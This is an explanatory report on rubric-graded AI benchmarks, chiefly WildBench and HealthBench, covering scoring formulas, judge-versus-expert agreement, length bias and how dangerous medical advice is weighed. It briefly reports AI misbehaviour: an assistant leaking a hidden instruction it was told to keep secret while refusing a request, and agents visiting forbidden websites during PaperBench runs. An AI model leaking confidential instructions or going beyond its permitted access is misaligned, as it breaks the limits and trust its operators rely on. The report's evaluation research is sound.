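# Rubric-graded benchmarks for AI in health, paper replication and web tasks

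## What it means to grade an AI system by rubric

A rubric is a set of written criteria for grading the output of one task. Teachers mark essays this way, and since about 2023 AI researchers have used rubrics to grade work that has no single right answer, such as a reply to a worried patient or a shopping list compiled from live websites. Researchers collect such tasks into a benchmark, a fixed set that many AI systems attempt. They write criteria for each task, and a judge, usually another AI model, decides which criteria the output meets. A formula then turns those decisions into a score.

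In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that a rubric should state its criteria in ordinary language, organise them explicitly, keep them independent of one another, and word each so that another grader could check it and reach the same result. Researchers often use the term more loosely, and some AI papers apply it to each individual criterion. Some educators are stricter and reserve the word for tools that describe several levels of quality, calling a list of yes/no items a checklist. By that definition, most AI rubrics are weighted checklists.

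### Where answer keys and test programs fall short

The simplest way to grade a model is to compare its answer with a stored one, as in a multiple-choice exam. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *WildBench* that such exams miss the open-ended problems people bring to chatbots. One user in their data asked for a poetic, data-filled essay of over 1,200 words on the economic impact of the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. An answer key can't be used to grade an essay like that. Software can count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, as the older measures BLEU and ROUGE do. But according to *CalibratedRubric* (2026), those counts track expert judgment only weakly on long work such as a financial research report.

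Stored answers also go out of date. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) gives the example of a shop's catalogue, where a correct list of furniture within a budget may be wrong a month later. Earlier tests of web search mostly avoided this problem by asking questions with one fixed answer, often a single name or number, which made them less like real searches. A rubric instead lists conditions that any correct answer must meet, such as that each item is within the budget and that the linked page shows the stated price. The task writer can set these conditions in advance, even though nobody can predict the correct list.

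Test programs, which run software and check its output, fail for a different reason. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ask AI systems to rebuild the experiments in machine-learning papers from scratch. They found no way for a program to grade the result, because the work has hundreds of parts and a published paper does not settle how much each part matters. They split the work into small requirements and asked one author of each paper what was important. A rubric makes a vague task gradable by settling choices that the task left open, and the team concedes that many other rubrics for the same paper would be just as valid.

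### One task, start to finish

Suppose a user asks an AI model for a note to a neighbour who will look after a diabetic cat over the weekend. The rubric's author writes four criteria, weighted by importance: the note states the insulin dose and injection times (weight 4), explains what to do if the cat refuses food (3), gives the vet's telephone number (2), and fits on one page (1). The judge reads the note and marks each criterion as met or not met. In this example, the note meets every criterion except the one about refused food.

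The step from verdicts to a score is aggregation. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for this kind of grading, give a general rule for it:

score = (sum of the weights of all met criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights), held between 0 and 1

The cat note scores 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70. A criterion can also have a negative weight, so that meeting it lowers the score. If the author adds a criterion worth −4, "tells the neighbour to double a missed dose", and the note does so, the score falls to 3 ÷ 10. The 0.70 is a partial score, because it gives credit for the share of the work done. A stricter measure is the full success rate, the share of tasks on which the output meets every requirement or a threshold close to that. This note would fail a test that required every requirement to be met.

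The wording of a criterion matters as much as its weight, because a judge must be able to decide from the available evidence whether the criterion is met. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) discarded about 6% of the criteria they took from existing benchmarks as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A demand for the "most up-to-date" information, for example, is ambiguous unless it specifies a date or a source. They also chose to use only yes/no verdicts, because a graded scale needs its own design and human graders apply it less consistently.

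The judge's instructions can be very narrow. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), the judge must answer YES or NO on one criterion and disregard its own opinions and any outside knowledge. This keeps the judge from inventing standards, but it also means that a note with ten times the proper dose would pass a criterion that reads "states the insulin dose". The rubric's author therefore has to write the correct dose into the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch put each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so that a good impression on one point does not affect the verdict on the next.

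To test how well the judge grades, researchers run a meta-evaluation. They have human experts, in this case vets, grade the same notes by the same criteria, then compare their verdicts with the judge's.

### An overall verdict, a list or a tree

The same four criteria can be used in different ways. An author can give them to the judge as questions to consider before giving the whole note a single grade, perhaps 7 out of 10. No formula determines that grade from the criteria. A judge might decide that the lack of advice about refused food ruins the note, or might barely notice it, and the score does not show which. Chen and colleagues call this holistic grading and treat it as a forerunner of rubric grading proper.

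The author can instead have the judge mark each criterion separately and let a formula add up the marks. The 0.70 came from a list scored this way, so anyone can trace the missing 0.30 to the criterion where it was lost.

A tree groups the criteria into branches. The author might put the dose and the refused food under a branch for the cat's health, with weight 3, and the telephone number and the page limit under a branch for practical matters, with weight 1. The judge marks only the criteria at the bottom of the tree, called leaves. With equal weights inside each branch, the health branch scores 0.5 and the practical branch 1, so the whole note scores 0.625. Some trees also contain critical criteria, and failing one sets the whole branch above it to zero. If the advice about refused food is critical, the health branch drops to 0 and the note to 0.25. The same note with the same four verdicts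 can therefore score 0.70, 0.625 or 0.25, depending on how the author arranged the criteria. This means that scores from two benchmarks with different rules are not on a common scale, even if both run from 0 to 1.

Four benchmarks established these forms for AI systems. Lin and colleagues released WildBench in March 2024 and a second version that May, with 1,024 tasks from logs of real conversations between people and chatbots. The judge grades a model's reply, either by itself or against another model's, using a checklist of five to ten questions to guide one overall verdict. OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. Its judge grades a model's reply in a conversation about health against separately weighted criteria that physicians wrote.

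The other two benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The software and prompts that turn a model into an agent are called its scaffold. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025. Agents rebuild the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and the judge grades their code and the output of a fresh run, using trees with 8,316 leaves in all. Researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon published Mind2Web 2, which has 130 research tasks on the live web, in June 2025. The judge grades the agent's written answer using a tree that covers correctness and attribution, which is whether a cited source supports the statement it is cited for.

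WildBench and HealthBench involve no tools or long chains of action. A high score on either is therefore evidence of how well a model replies in conversation, but little direct evidence of whether an agent will finish a job.

### A reply, a product or a record of actions

Designers of agent benchmarks also choose whether the judge sees the product, such as a research report or a folder of code, or the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did. A product can look fine even if the process was bad. Chen and colleagues give the example of a correct answer based on faulty reasoning, which only checking the steps will expose. PaperBench's rubrics cover only the product, so its makers search the agents' logs separately for visits to forbidden websites.

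Peng and colleagues use a condensed version of a real case to show what a record can reveal. A user asks an assistant to open a file and paste a secret key from it. The assistant correctly refuses, but its refusal quotes a hidden instruction it was told not to mention. An AI judge marked the criterion about keeping the instruction hidden as met because the assistant had refused, while the human label was "not met". Records are also much longer than products. In Peng and colleagues' data, research reports averaged about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the records of coding agents about 49,400.

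Criteria for grading a record of an agent's actions often describe faults. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) has a judge look for 28 behaviours in each attempt at a command-line task, in areas such as diagnosis, testing and the protection of finished work. The judge flags a behaviour only on specific evidence, and a lower count is better. Grading usually requires evidence of merit, so an agent loses credit if the judge overlooks a merit in its report. Here the judge needs evidence of a fault, so the agent is not penalised for any the judge overlooks in a long record.

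### From essay marking to AI judges

Educators met most of these problems first. *What Is Old Is New Again*, a history of writing assessment in the United States, credits Milo Hillegas with the first writing scale, in 1912. Teachers placed a pupil's essay on the scale by comparing it with sample texts that ranged from nearly incomprehensible writing to Jane Austen. Within a year, Franklin Johnson, a school administrator, objected that the scale ignored content and originality, and likened using it to finding weight with a yardstick. Scales that scored separate elements of writing followed in the 1920s.

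The best-known evidence of how people grade without shared criteria is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961). In that study, 53 readers from six fields, among them English teachers, lawyers and business executives, graded 300 essays by college freshmen on a nine-point scale, with no attempt to control their standards. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven or more. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking. Part of the disagreement was systematic, as the readers fell into five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good. This work led to a rubric that scored ideas, form, style, mechanics and wording separately. In 1966 another group kept a single overall grade but first trained the readers together on sample essays, so the choice between one grade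 and separate criteria is at least sixty years old. Rubrics were still being criticized in schools in 1997, when *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics*, an article from the education publisher ASCD, described many of them as so flawed that they were "almost worthless".

AI researchers went through a similar sequence much faster. In 2023, MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, used a language model to give each answer an overall grade, while G-Eval used one to score several dimensions of quality separately. *ARB* (2023), a benchmark of advanced reasoning problems, had GPT-4 write a rubric from a reference solution and then grade by it. The rubrics covered the important steps well but allocated points poorly. AI judges are attractive mostly because they save labour. Starace and colleagues found that a human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt to replicate one paper.

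### Measuring whether a judge agrees with experts

For met/not-met verdicts, a meta-evaluation starts from four counts. Take an invented set of 100 verdicts in which the expert marks 80 criteria as met:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Expert: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The usual measures come from this table. The last column gives their values for a judge that always answers "met".

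| Measure | Definition | This judge | Always "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the expert's | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Precision | Of the criteria the judge marks as met, the share the expert also marks as met | 76 ÷ 86 = 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Recall | Of the criteria the expert marks as met, the share the judge also marks as met | 76 ÷ 80 = 0.95 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
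| Balanced accuracy | Average of the recall on "met" and the same share for "not met" | (0.95 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.725 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.51 | 0 |

Chance agreement, in the last row, is how often two graders would match if each assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own overall share of "met" verdicts. Here it is 0.86 × 0.80 for "met" plus 0.14 × 0.20 for "not met", or 0.716, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.716) ÷ (1 − 0.716).

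The useless judge gets respectable accuracy and F1 scores because most of the criteria are met. Balanced accuracy and kappa show that it is useless, and they also reveal the weakness of the first judge, which passed half of the 20 failures. Real data are similarly imbalanced. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 individual physician verdicts in HealthBench's meta-evaluation data, 77.0% of them "met". A judge that marked every criterion "met" without reading the replies would therefore match 77% of those verdicts.

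HealthBench guards against this by using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". (In PaperBench, "macro" instead refers to an average across papers.) Peng and colleagues use balanced accuracy, calculated within each category of criteria and then averaged across categories.

Raw agreement can put two comparisons in the wrong order because it includes agreement by chance. Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges mark the same research reports, and the judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort HealthBench's criteria by type, agreement was slightly higher, at 80%, but chance alone would have produced 65%, so kappa (in a version for more than two graders) was only about 0.43. The two groups of people who labelled Peng and colleagues' data agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.808.

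## Checklists that guide an overall verdict: WildBench

WildBench is the oldest of these four benchmarks. Its judge uses the checklists only as a guide, and writes an analysis of the reply before giving an overall verdict. Lin and colleagues added the checklists because they thought that even people find it hard to say which of two replies is better without a fixed standard.

### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

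The tasks come from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between real users and chatbots. Lin and colleagues discarded requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, toxic exchanges and anything not in English. To limit repetition, they kept only the last conversation from each device and dropped requests that closely resembled others.

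Three models (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus) then rated each task from "very easy" to "very hard" on a five-point scale, based on the knowledge and reasoning it would need. The team removed only the tasks that all three rated easy or very easy. It drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, which kept the mix of topics close to WildChat's. Human reviewers, helped by GPT-4-Turbo's summaries of what each user wanted, removed the tasks that made no sense and kept 1,024. The WildChat team agreed to leave these out of its public data so that developers would not accidentally train on them.

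WildBench's requests average 979 characters, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval, an earlier benchmark with an AI judge. AlpacaEval's tasks include "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. The choice of tasks may affect which model wins. AlpacaEval ranked a specially tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters above the standard version with 70 billion, while WildBench ranked them the other way round. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to AlpacaEval's tasks and judging prompt. They had no human ratings for the smaller model, so they could not check which ranking people would agree with.

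### The checklist for one essay

Lin and colleagues combined checklist questions drafted by GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus so that the standard would not come from a single model. People then checked that the questions were clear, interpretable and relevant, but this would not necessarily show whether any questions were missing.

The request for a poetic essay on the G20 summit shows how much the questions differ. Lin and colleagues print six of them, shortened here:

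| Question about the essay | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|
| Is it longer than 1,200 words? | Count the words |
| Does it refer to the role of young people? | Find a passage |
| Does it include ancient Indian historical references? | Find a passage |
| Does it include a "significant amount" of data on the summit's impact? | Find the data, then decide how much is significant |
| Is the language beautiful and poetic, with an extensive vocabulary? | Rely on taste |
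| Is the structure clear and logical? | Rely mostly on taste |

Two readers should agree on the first three questions, but they could easily disagree on the last two. The user never asked for a clear structure, so that question came from the models that drafted the list. None of the six questions covers whether the data are true, so an essay full of invented trade figures could pass them all.

The judge can still take the invented figures into account. Its instructions say to use the checklist as a guide but "do not limit your assessment to the checklist", and the scoring scale lists factual errors as a reason for a middling grade. But the judge sees only the conversation, the reply and the checklist, so it can check the figures only against what it already knows. The same limit applies to technical tasks. In an example from Lin and colleagues' conference poster, a user complains that a chatbot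 has repeated a spreadsheet formula that doesn't work, and asks for an alternative. One checklist question is whether the new formula does what the user needs, and the judge must answer it without testing the formula in a spreadsheet.

### Two ways to turn a verdict into a number

For the first measure, WB-Score, the judge (GPT-4-Turbo) grades one reply from 1 to 10. A 1 or 2 means that the reply makes no sense, 5 or 6 that it is fair but has problems, and 9 or 10 that it is perfect. Lin and colleagues convert each grade *S* and then average the results over all tasks:

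converted score = (*S* − 5) × 2

WildBench converts each grade by subtracting 5 and doubling the result, so a barely acceptable 5 becomes 0, a 10 stays 10, and a 1 becomes −8. The published scores fit this formula only if the result is also multiplied by ten. GPT-4o's 65.3, the best in the paper, then corresponds to an average grade of about 8.3. Lin and colleagues say the conversion helps to tell good models apart. It spreads the scores out, but because it widens every gap by the same factor, it can't change the order of the models or how well their scores correlate with anything else.

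For WB-Reward, the judge compares two models' replies to the same task. The tested model gets +1 if its reply is much better, +0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. Lin and colleagues used three baseline models of different strength as opponents because comparisons with a single one can be noisy and biased. GPT-4o averaged 0.015 against GPT-4-Turbo, 0.463 against Claude 3 Haiku and 0.593 against Llama 2 70B, for an overall reward of 0.357. It was therefore about level with GPT-4-Turbo and ahead of the two weaker models.

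GPT-4-Turbo therefore helped to select the tasks and write the checklists, served as a baseline and the judge, and came second in the results, so it may have favoured its own answers. Lin and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges and found that the ranking hardly changed. This makes simple self-favouritism less likely, but all three judges could still share some preferences.

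The scores are now of historical interest, and they changed even within 2024. On the September 2024 leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 59.3, down from 65.3, and Claude 3 Opus scored 51.7, down from 63.1. The gap between them grew from 2.2 points to 7.6. WB-Scores are comparable only within the same version of the leaderboard.

### Longer replies and the rule for ties

Length bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a longer reply merely because it is longer. It matters for any benchmark with an AI judge, because a developer could raise a model's score by making it wordier. WildBench's remedy applies to the comparisons. If the winning reply is only slightly better and is more than *K* characters longer than the other, the result becomes a tie. With *K* at 500, a 3,200-character reply that narrowly beats one of 2,500 characters earns 0 instead of +0.5. If the judge calls it much better, it keeps its full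 +1. Visitors to the leaderboard could set their own *K*, or turn the rule off. WB-Score has no such correction. (HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, has its own length adjustment.)

Lin and colleagues chose 500 because it gave the best match with human ratings. They concluded that the rule works, but their figures offer little support for this conclusion. Across the 14 models they compared, the correlation with human ratings is 0.973 without the rule and 0.976 with it. For the top six models, it is 0.984 either way.

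The WildBench paper also argues that the benchmark resists length bias because some wordy models rank low. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B wrote replies of nearly the same length, about 2,970 characters, yet came 33rd and 5th out of 40. This shows that length alone doesn't determine rank, but longer replies could still have an advantage. A proper test would hold quality constant and change only the length.

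Researchers have since run such tests, with mixed results. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used some pairs in which the longer reply contained only filler and others in which it was more complete. All five judges usually preferred the complete reply, but most leaned towards longer replies overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured only a tiny bias in all 21 judges, about a tenth of the effects reported around 2023, but cautions that it used one rubric and one way of measuring length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that verbosity still biased all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, although they had almost no bias towards whichever reply came first or second. Length bias has probably shrunk since WildBench came out, but it varies enough between judges and tests that a benchmark's makers still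 need to measure it.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Lin and colleagues validated WildBench against Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. The site uses the votes to give each model an Elo rating. The main results are Pearson correlations with the ratings for difficult English prompts from May 2024. They were 0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.95 for WB-Score, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

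Those figures cover the top six of the 14 models that had results on every benchmark being compared. Lin and colleagues chose the top six because future models will compete with the best. The table adds the results for all 14. Its last column is Spearman's correlation, which is based only on the order of the models. Arena-Hard is another benchmark with an AI judge, and the second AlpacaEval row includes a correction for response length.

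| Benchmark | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward (*K* = 500) | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 |

WB-Reward has the highest correlation in every column. WB-Score outperforms the other benchmarks only on the top six models. Over all 14 models, both versions of AlpacaEval have a higher Pearson correlation than WB-Score.

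With only six models, replacing one can also change the correlations a lot. Llama 3 8B took the last place with an Arena rating of 1144, and Qwen1.5 72B just missed it with 1143, a difference far too small to be meaningful. If Qwen replaces Llama, the published scores give a correlation of 0.90 for WB-Reward instead of the headline 0.98, and 0.91 for WB-Score instead of 0.955. Arena-Hard's correlation also falls, to 0.86, so WildBench stays ahead.

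A high correlation with Chatbot Arena also doesn't show that the judge grades individual replies accurately. Each model's score is an average over 1,024 tasks, so the judge could misgrade many replies and still rank the models correctly, provided its mistakes were spread evenly. Testing individual verdicts requires a meta-evaluation like the one described for the cat-sitting notes.

Voters may also miss factual errors. Someone who votes for the more beautiful G20 essay may not have checked its trade figures. If the judge chooses the same essay for the same reason, the two agree and any error in the figures goes unnoticed. Voters and the judge may also share a preference for long replies. Among the 14 models, average reply length has a correlation of 0.55 with the Arena rating. This may be because better models write more or because voters like long replies. If voters do prefer length, choosing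 *K* to match their ratings preserves that bias.

Arena ratings are also purely relative. *HELM Instruct* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, makes this point about GPT-4, which then had a rating of 1162. Readers could tell from that rating that people preferred GPT-4 to lower-rated models, but not whether it made things up 1% of the time or 50%.

WildBench's leaderboard later added WB-Elo, a measure even closer to Chatbot Arena. According to *WB-Elo Computation*, a note on the method, each model with an Arena rating starts from that rating, and every other model starts from 1000. A model then beats another on a task if its grade is at least three points higher. Using grades to decide wins was mainly a way to save money, since judging every pair among 50 models directly would have cost about $18,000, compared with $250 for grading each model once. But because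 WB-Elo starts from Arena ratings, its agreement with them is not independent evidence that the judge is good.

### Whether the checklist helps

Lin and colleagues tested the checklist by deleting it from the judge's prompt. WB-Score's correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.925 to 0.905, a small change for so few models, and they give no margin of error. The paper's main table also gives 0.940 instead of 0.925 for what seems to be the same measure with the checklist, an unexplained discrepancy only slightly smaller than the drop.

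Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They had GPT-4o write checklists in six different ways and gave them to eight AI judges, most of them fairly small. Unlike WildBench's judge, these had to answer each checklist question before giving an overall verdict. When the task was to pick the better of two replies, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. When the task was to grade a single reply from 1 to 5, no kind of checklist was best for all the judges, but each judge's grades were closer to those of human experts with its best kind than with no checklist, and further away with its worst kind.

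This suggests that a checklist is a safer aid for comparisons like WB-Reward than for single grades like WB-Score. But the three experts who graded the single replies agreed only moderately with one another (coefficients of 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones), so their grades were a weak standard. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many of the questions that moved a judge's grades away from the experts' were reasonable, and often matched questions that people had written for the same task. In those cases the experts' overall grades may have been wrong.

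### WildBench since 2025

WildBench has been used for longer as part of other evaluations than as a standalone comparison of 2024 models. In March 2025 Stanford CRFM made it one of five tests in HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard that launched with 22 models. The leaderboard uses 1,000 of WildBench's tasks, scored with WB-Score, to test dialogue. The other four tests cover general knowledge, scientific reasoning, instruction following and mathematics. HELM, the software behind the leaderboard, went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

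Researchers also use WildBench to compare training methods. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a way to train models on signs of user dissatisfaction. Its tuned 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.27, compared with 59.30 for GPT-4o. The tuned model's replies were longer, averaging 4,275 characters to GPT-4o's 3,724. WB-Score doesn't correct for length, so it is unclear from the scores alone how much the extra length affected the result.

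## Points gained and lost on separate criteria: HealthBench

In HealthBench, each criterion that the judge marks as met adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, so points for useful advice can offset points lost for dangerous advice in the same reply. Unlike WildBench, HealthBench has no overall verdict.

### 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and together they created its conversations specifically for the test. The conversations span 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, a news article from The Decoder at the launch.

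*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations in two formats, a single message from the user or a longer exchange with a chatbot. Both end with a message from the user, and the tested model writes only the next reply. A model can earn points for asking how long a user's pain has lasted, but it never gets an answer.

Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The counts are from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the benchmark.

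| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits the advice to local diseases and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Is open about what is unclear |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Suits its language to a layperson or a professional |
| Context seeking | 594 | Asks for important details that are missing |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Sends urgent cases to care without raising false alarms |
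| Health data tasks | 477 | Summarises notes, interprets test results or drafts documents accurately |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives neither too little detail nor too much |

Physicians wrote an average of about ten criteria per conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Each criterion belongs to one of five "axes", or kinds of quality: completeness (39% of criteria), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%). Completeness criteria, the most common kind, concern whether a reply includes something, which gives longer replies an advantage.

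The physicians set the point values by judgment. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench neither explains clearly why one element ranks above another nor formally links its rankings to medical evidence. GAPS generates its own rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes each criterion easier to justify, but guidelines are less likely to cover how to talk to a frightened patient or when to ask another question.

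OpenAI also released two subsets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations, graded only on 34 standard criteria, such as whether an emergency referral appears early and clearly. For each conversation, at least two physicians confirmed that the criteria applied. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that the leading models of early 2025 handled badly, so low initial scores were to be expected. Low scores on this subset are weak evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

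### From verdicts to a score

The judge, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and marks whether the reply meets that criterion. The score for the conversation is the total points of all met criteria divided by the sum of the positive points.

Take an invented conversation in which a parent asks what to do about a young child's fever. The rubric has five criteria:

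| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs that need urgent care | +10 | Yes |
| Asks for the child's age and weight | +7 | No |
| Gives the right interval between doses of paracetamol | +5 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | No |
| Recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but serious illness in children | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 25, for a score of 0.28. Without the aspirin it would have scored 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60. The aspirin criterion adds nothing to the denominator, because the best possible reply earns all the positive points and avoids every penalty. Marking a negative criterion "met" subtracts points, so a judge that takes "met" to mean the reply did well can make the score badly wrong.

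A single conversation can score below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues give a real example, with a reply from their own company's medical assistant. A clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The example lists four criteria: the reply calls for emergency help in its first two sentences (+10), mentions intravenous fluids (+7), recommends clotting factor at a specific dose (+8), and fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10). The reply earned only the points for fluids and lost 10 because it never told the clinician to call for help. Its score on these four criteria is (7 − 10) ÷ 25, or −0.12. It would have scored 17 ÷ 25, or 0.68, with a call for help in its opening, and 0.28 with the call at the very end. A rubric's author can give a failure more weight by covering it with two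 criteria, as here, where omitting the call makes a difference of up to 20 points.

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows OpenAI's procedure, notes that every conversation has equal weight, however many criteria it has. In Inspect Evals' version, individual scores can stay negative, and only the final average is limited to between 0 and 1. Ravichandran and colleagues instead raise each negative score to zero before averaging. Under that rule, conversations scoring 0.60 and −0.12 average 0.30 instead of 0.24, and adding more harmful advice to a reply already at zero doesn't lower its score. The difference matters most on Hard, where low scores are common. OpenAI reported a score of 0.0% for GPT-4o on Hard, so its average may well have been negative before it was limited to that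 range.

### When good advice offsets dangerous advice

In the fever example, a reply that met all four positive criteria but also recommended aspirin would score 17 ÷ 25, or 0.68. That is higher than the 0.60 for the less complete reply that didn't recommend aspirin, even though the less complete reply would be better for a parent.

How much a dangerous statement lowers the score also depends on the rubric's positive points. The aspirin lowers it by 0.32 when they total 25, but by only 0.10 when they total 80. A single criterion can subtract at most 10 points, while the positive total has no limit, so even the worst single error has less effect in a long rubric. A negative criterion also covers only errors that its author foresaw. Without a criterion about aspirin, the reply would have kept its 0.60, unless the aspirin broke a broader criterion about accuracy.

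The problem remains even when a rubric has no penalties. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example from the Consensus subset in which a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is deteriorating and short of oxygen. The assistant suggested a drug regimen and extra oxygen but gave no clear emergency referral. It still scored 5 out of 10 because it met the other criterion, which was to stay relevant and not ask for unnecessary information.

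Averaging over conversations hides dangerous failures in a similar way. The emergency theme makes up less than a tenth of the benchmark. A model that averaged 0.60 on everything else and 0 on every emergency would score 0.54 overall, the same as xAI's Grok 3 in May 2025. The main criticism of early results in *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (Berger, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) is that average scores had doubled in a year, but behaviour in emergencies remained unreliable and worst-case performance was about a third lower.

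*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold instead. Its Chinese medical benchmark has 30 equally weighted criteria per case. A reply earns nothing until it meets ten of them, then one twenty-first of the full credit for the tenth and for each one after that. Eleven models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8 to 32.9 out of 100 by this rule. Much of the drop comes from the formula itself, since a reply that meets 15 of 30 criteria gets 50% by plain counting but 6 ÷ 21, or 29%, with the threshold. The rule makes it harder to score well by meeting only a few criteria, but it gives no extra weight to the criteria that matter most for safety, so a reply can miss the key safety check, meet 25 others and still score very well. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work, so HealthBench has the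 better design on this point.

A critical criterion like the one for the cat-sitting note would be stricter than either, since recommending aspirin could reduce the reply's whole score to zero. The score would also depend heavily on one verdict, and physicians often disagree about individual verdicts.

OpenAI has responded by measuring some serious errors separately. Its safety report on GPT-5, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), includes three such measures, all based on criteria that at least two physicians validated. The figures below are from the accompanying chart.

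| Error rate | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements in difficult conversations | 15.8% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| Failure to inform the user properly in potentially urgent situations | 20.6% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Failure to adjust for local conditions | 13.7% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

These rates are more useful to someone worried about safety than a rise of a few points in the overall score. They still depend on an AI judge and cover just the errors that the physicians anticipated, so 0.0% means only that no such errors turned up in the test.

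### Checking GPT-4.1 against physicians

According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the 60,896 physician verdicts in HealthBench's meta-evaluation cover 29,511 cases, each with one criterion applied to one reply. Of the 262 physicians, 186 took part, usually two to a case. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, even though the criteria were the 34 OpenAI had chosen for the Consensus subset.

GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. A judge that marked everything as met would get about 0.44 on data with this balance of verdicts, so GPT-4.1 was clearly doing more than guessing the common answer. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement among the physicians themselves. (The physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of cases by simple count, so this range must come from a stricter measure than the share of matching verdicts.)

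On this evidence, GPT-4.1 was about as good a grader as another physician. Matching a physician is a sensible standard for replacing physicians with a cheaper grader, but a low one for trusting any single grade. If two physicians often disagree on whether a reply meets a criterion, a model can agree with both about equally often and still be wrong in many cases. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the disagreement to the particular case, and very little to some physicians being stricter than others.

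The test also covers only a small part of the benchmark. The physicians graded replies by the 34 shared criteria, while most of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria apply to only one conversation each. The meta-evaluation doesn't show whether a judge would find these easier or harder to apply. They could be easier, since "mentions intravenous fluids" leaves less room for opinion than "communicates clearly", or harder when they require specialist knowledge.

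Changing the judge can change the scores a lot. Inspect Evals reran several models with GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, as the judge. Most of these runs used 250 conversations instead of the full set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been updated in the meantime, so small differences mean little.

| Model and test | OpenAI's published score | Score with GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, full benchmark | 0.16 | 0.22 |
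| GPT-4o, full benchmark | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, full benchmark | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| o1, full benchmark | 0.42 | 0.40 |
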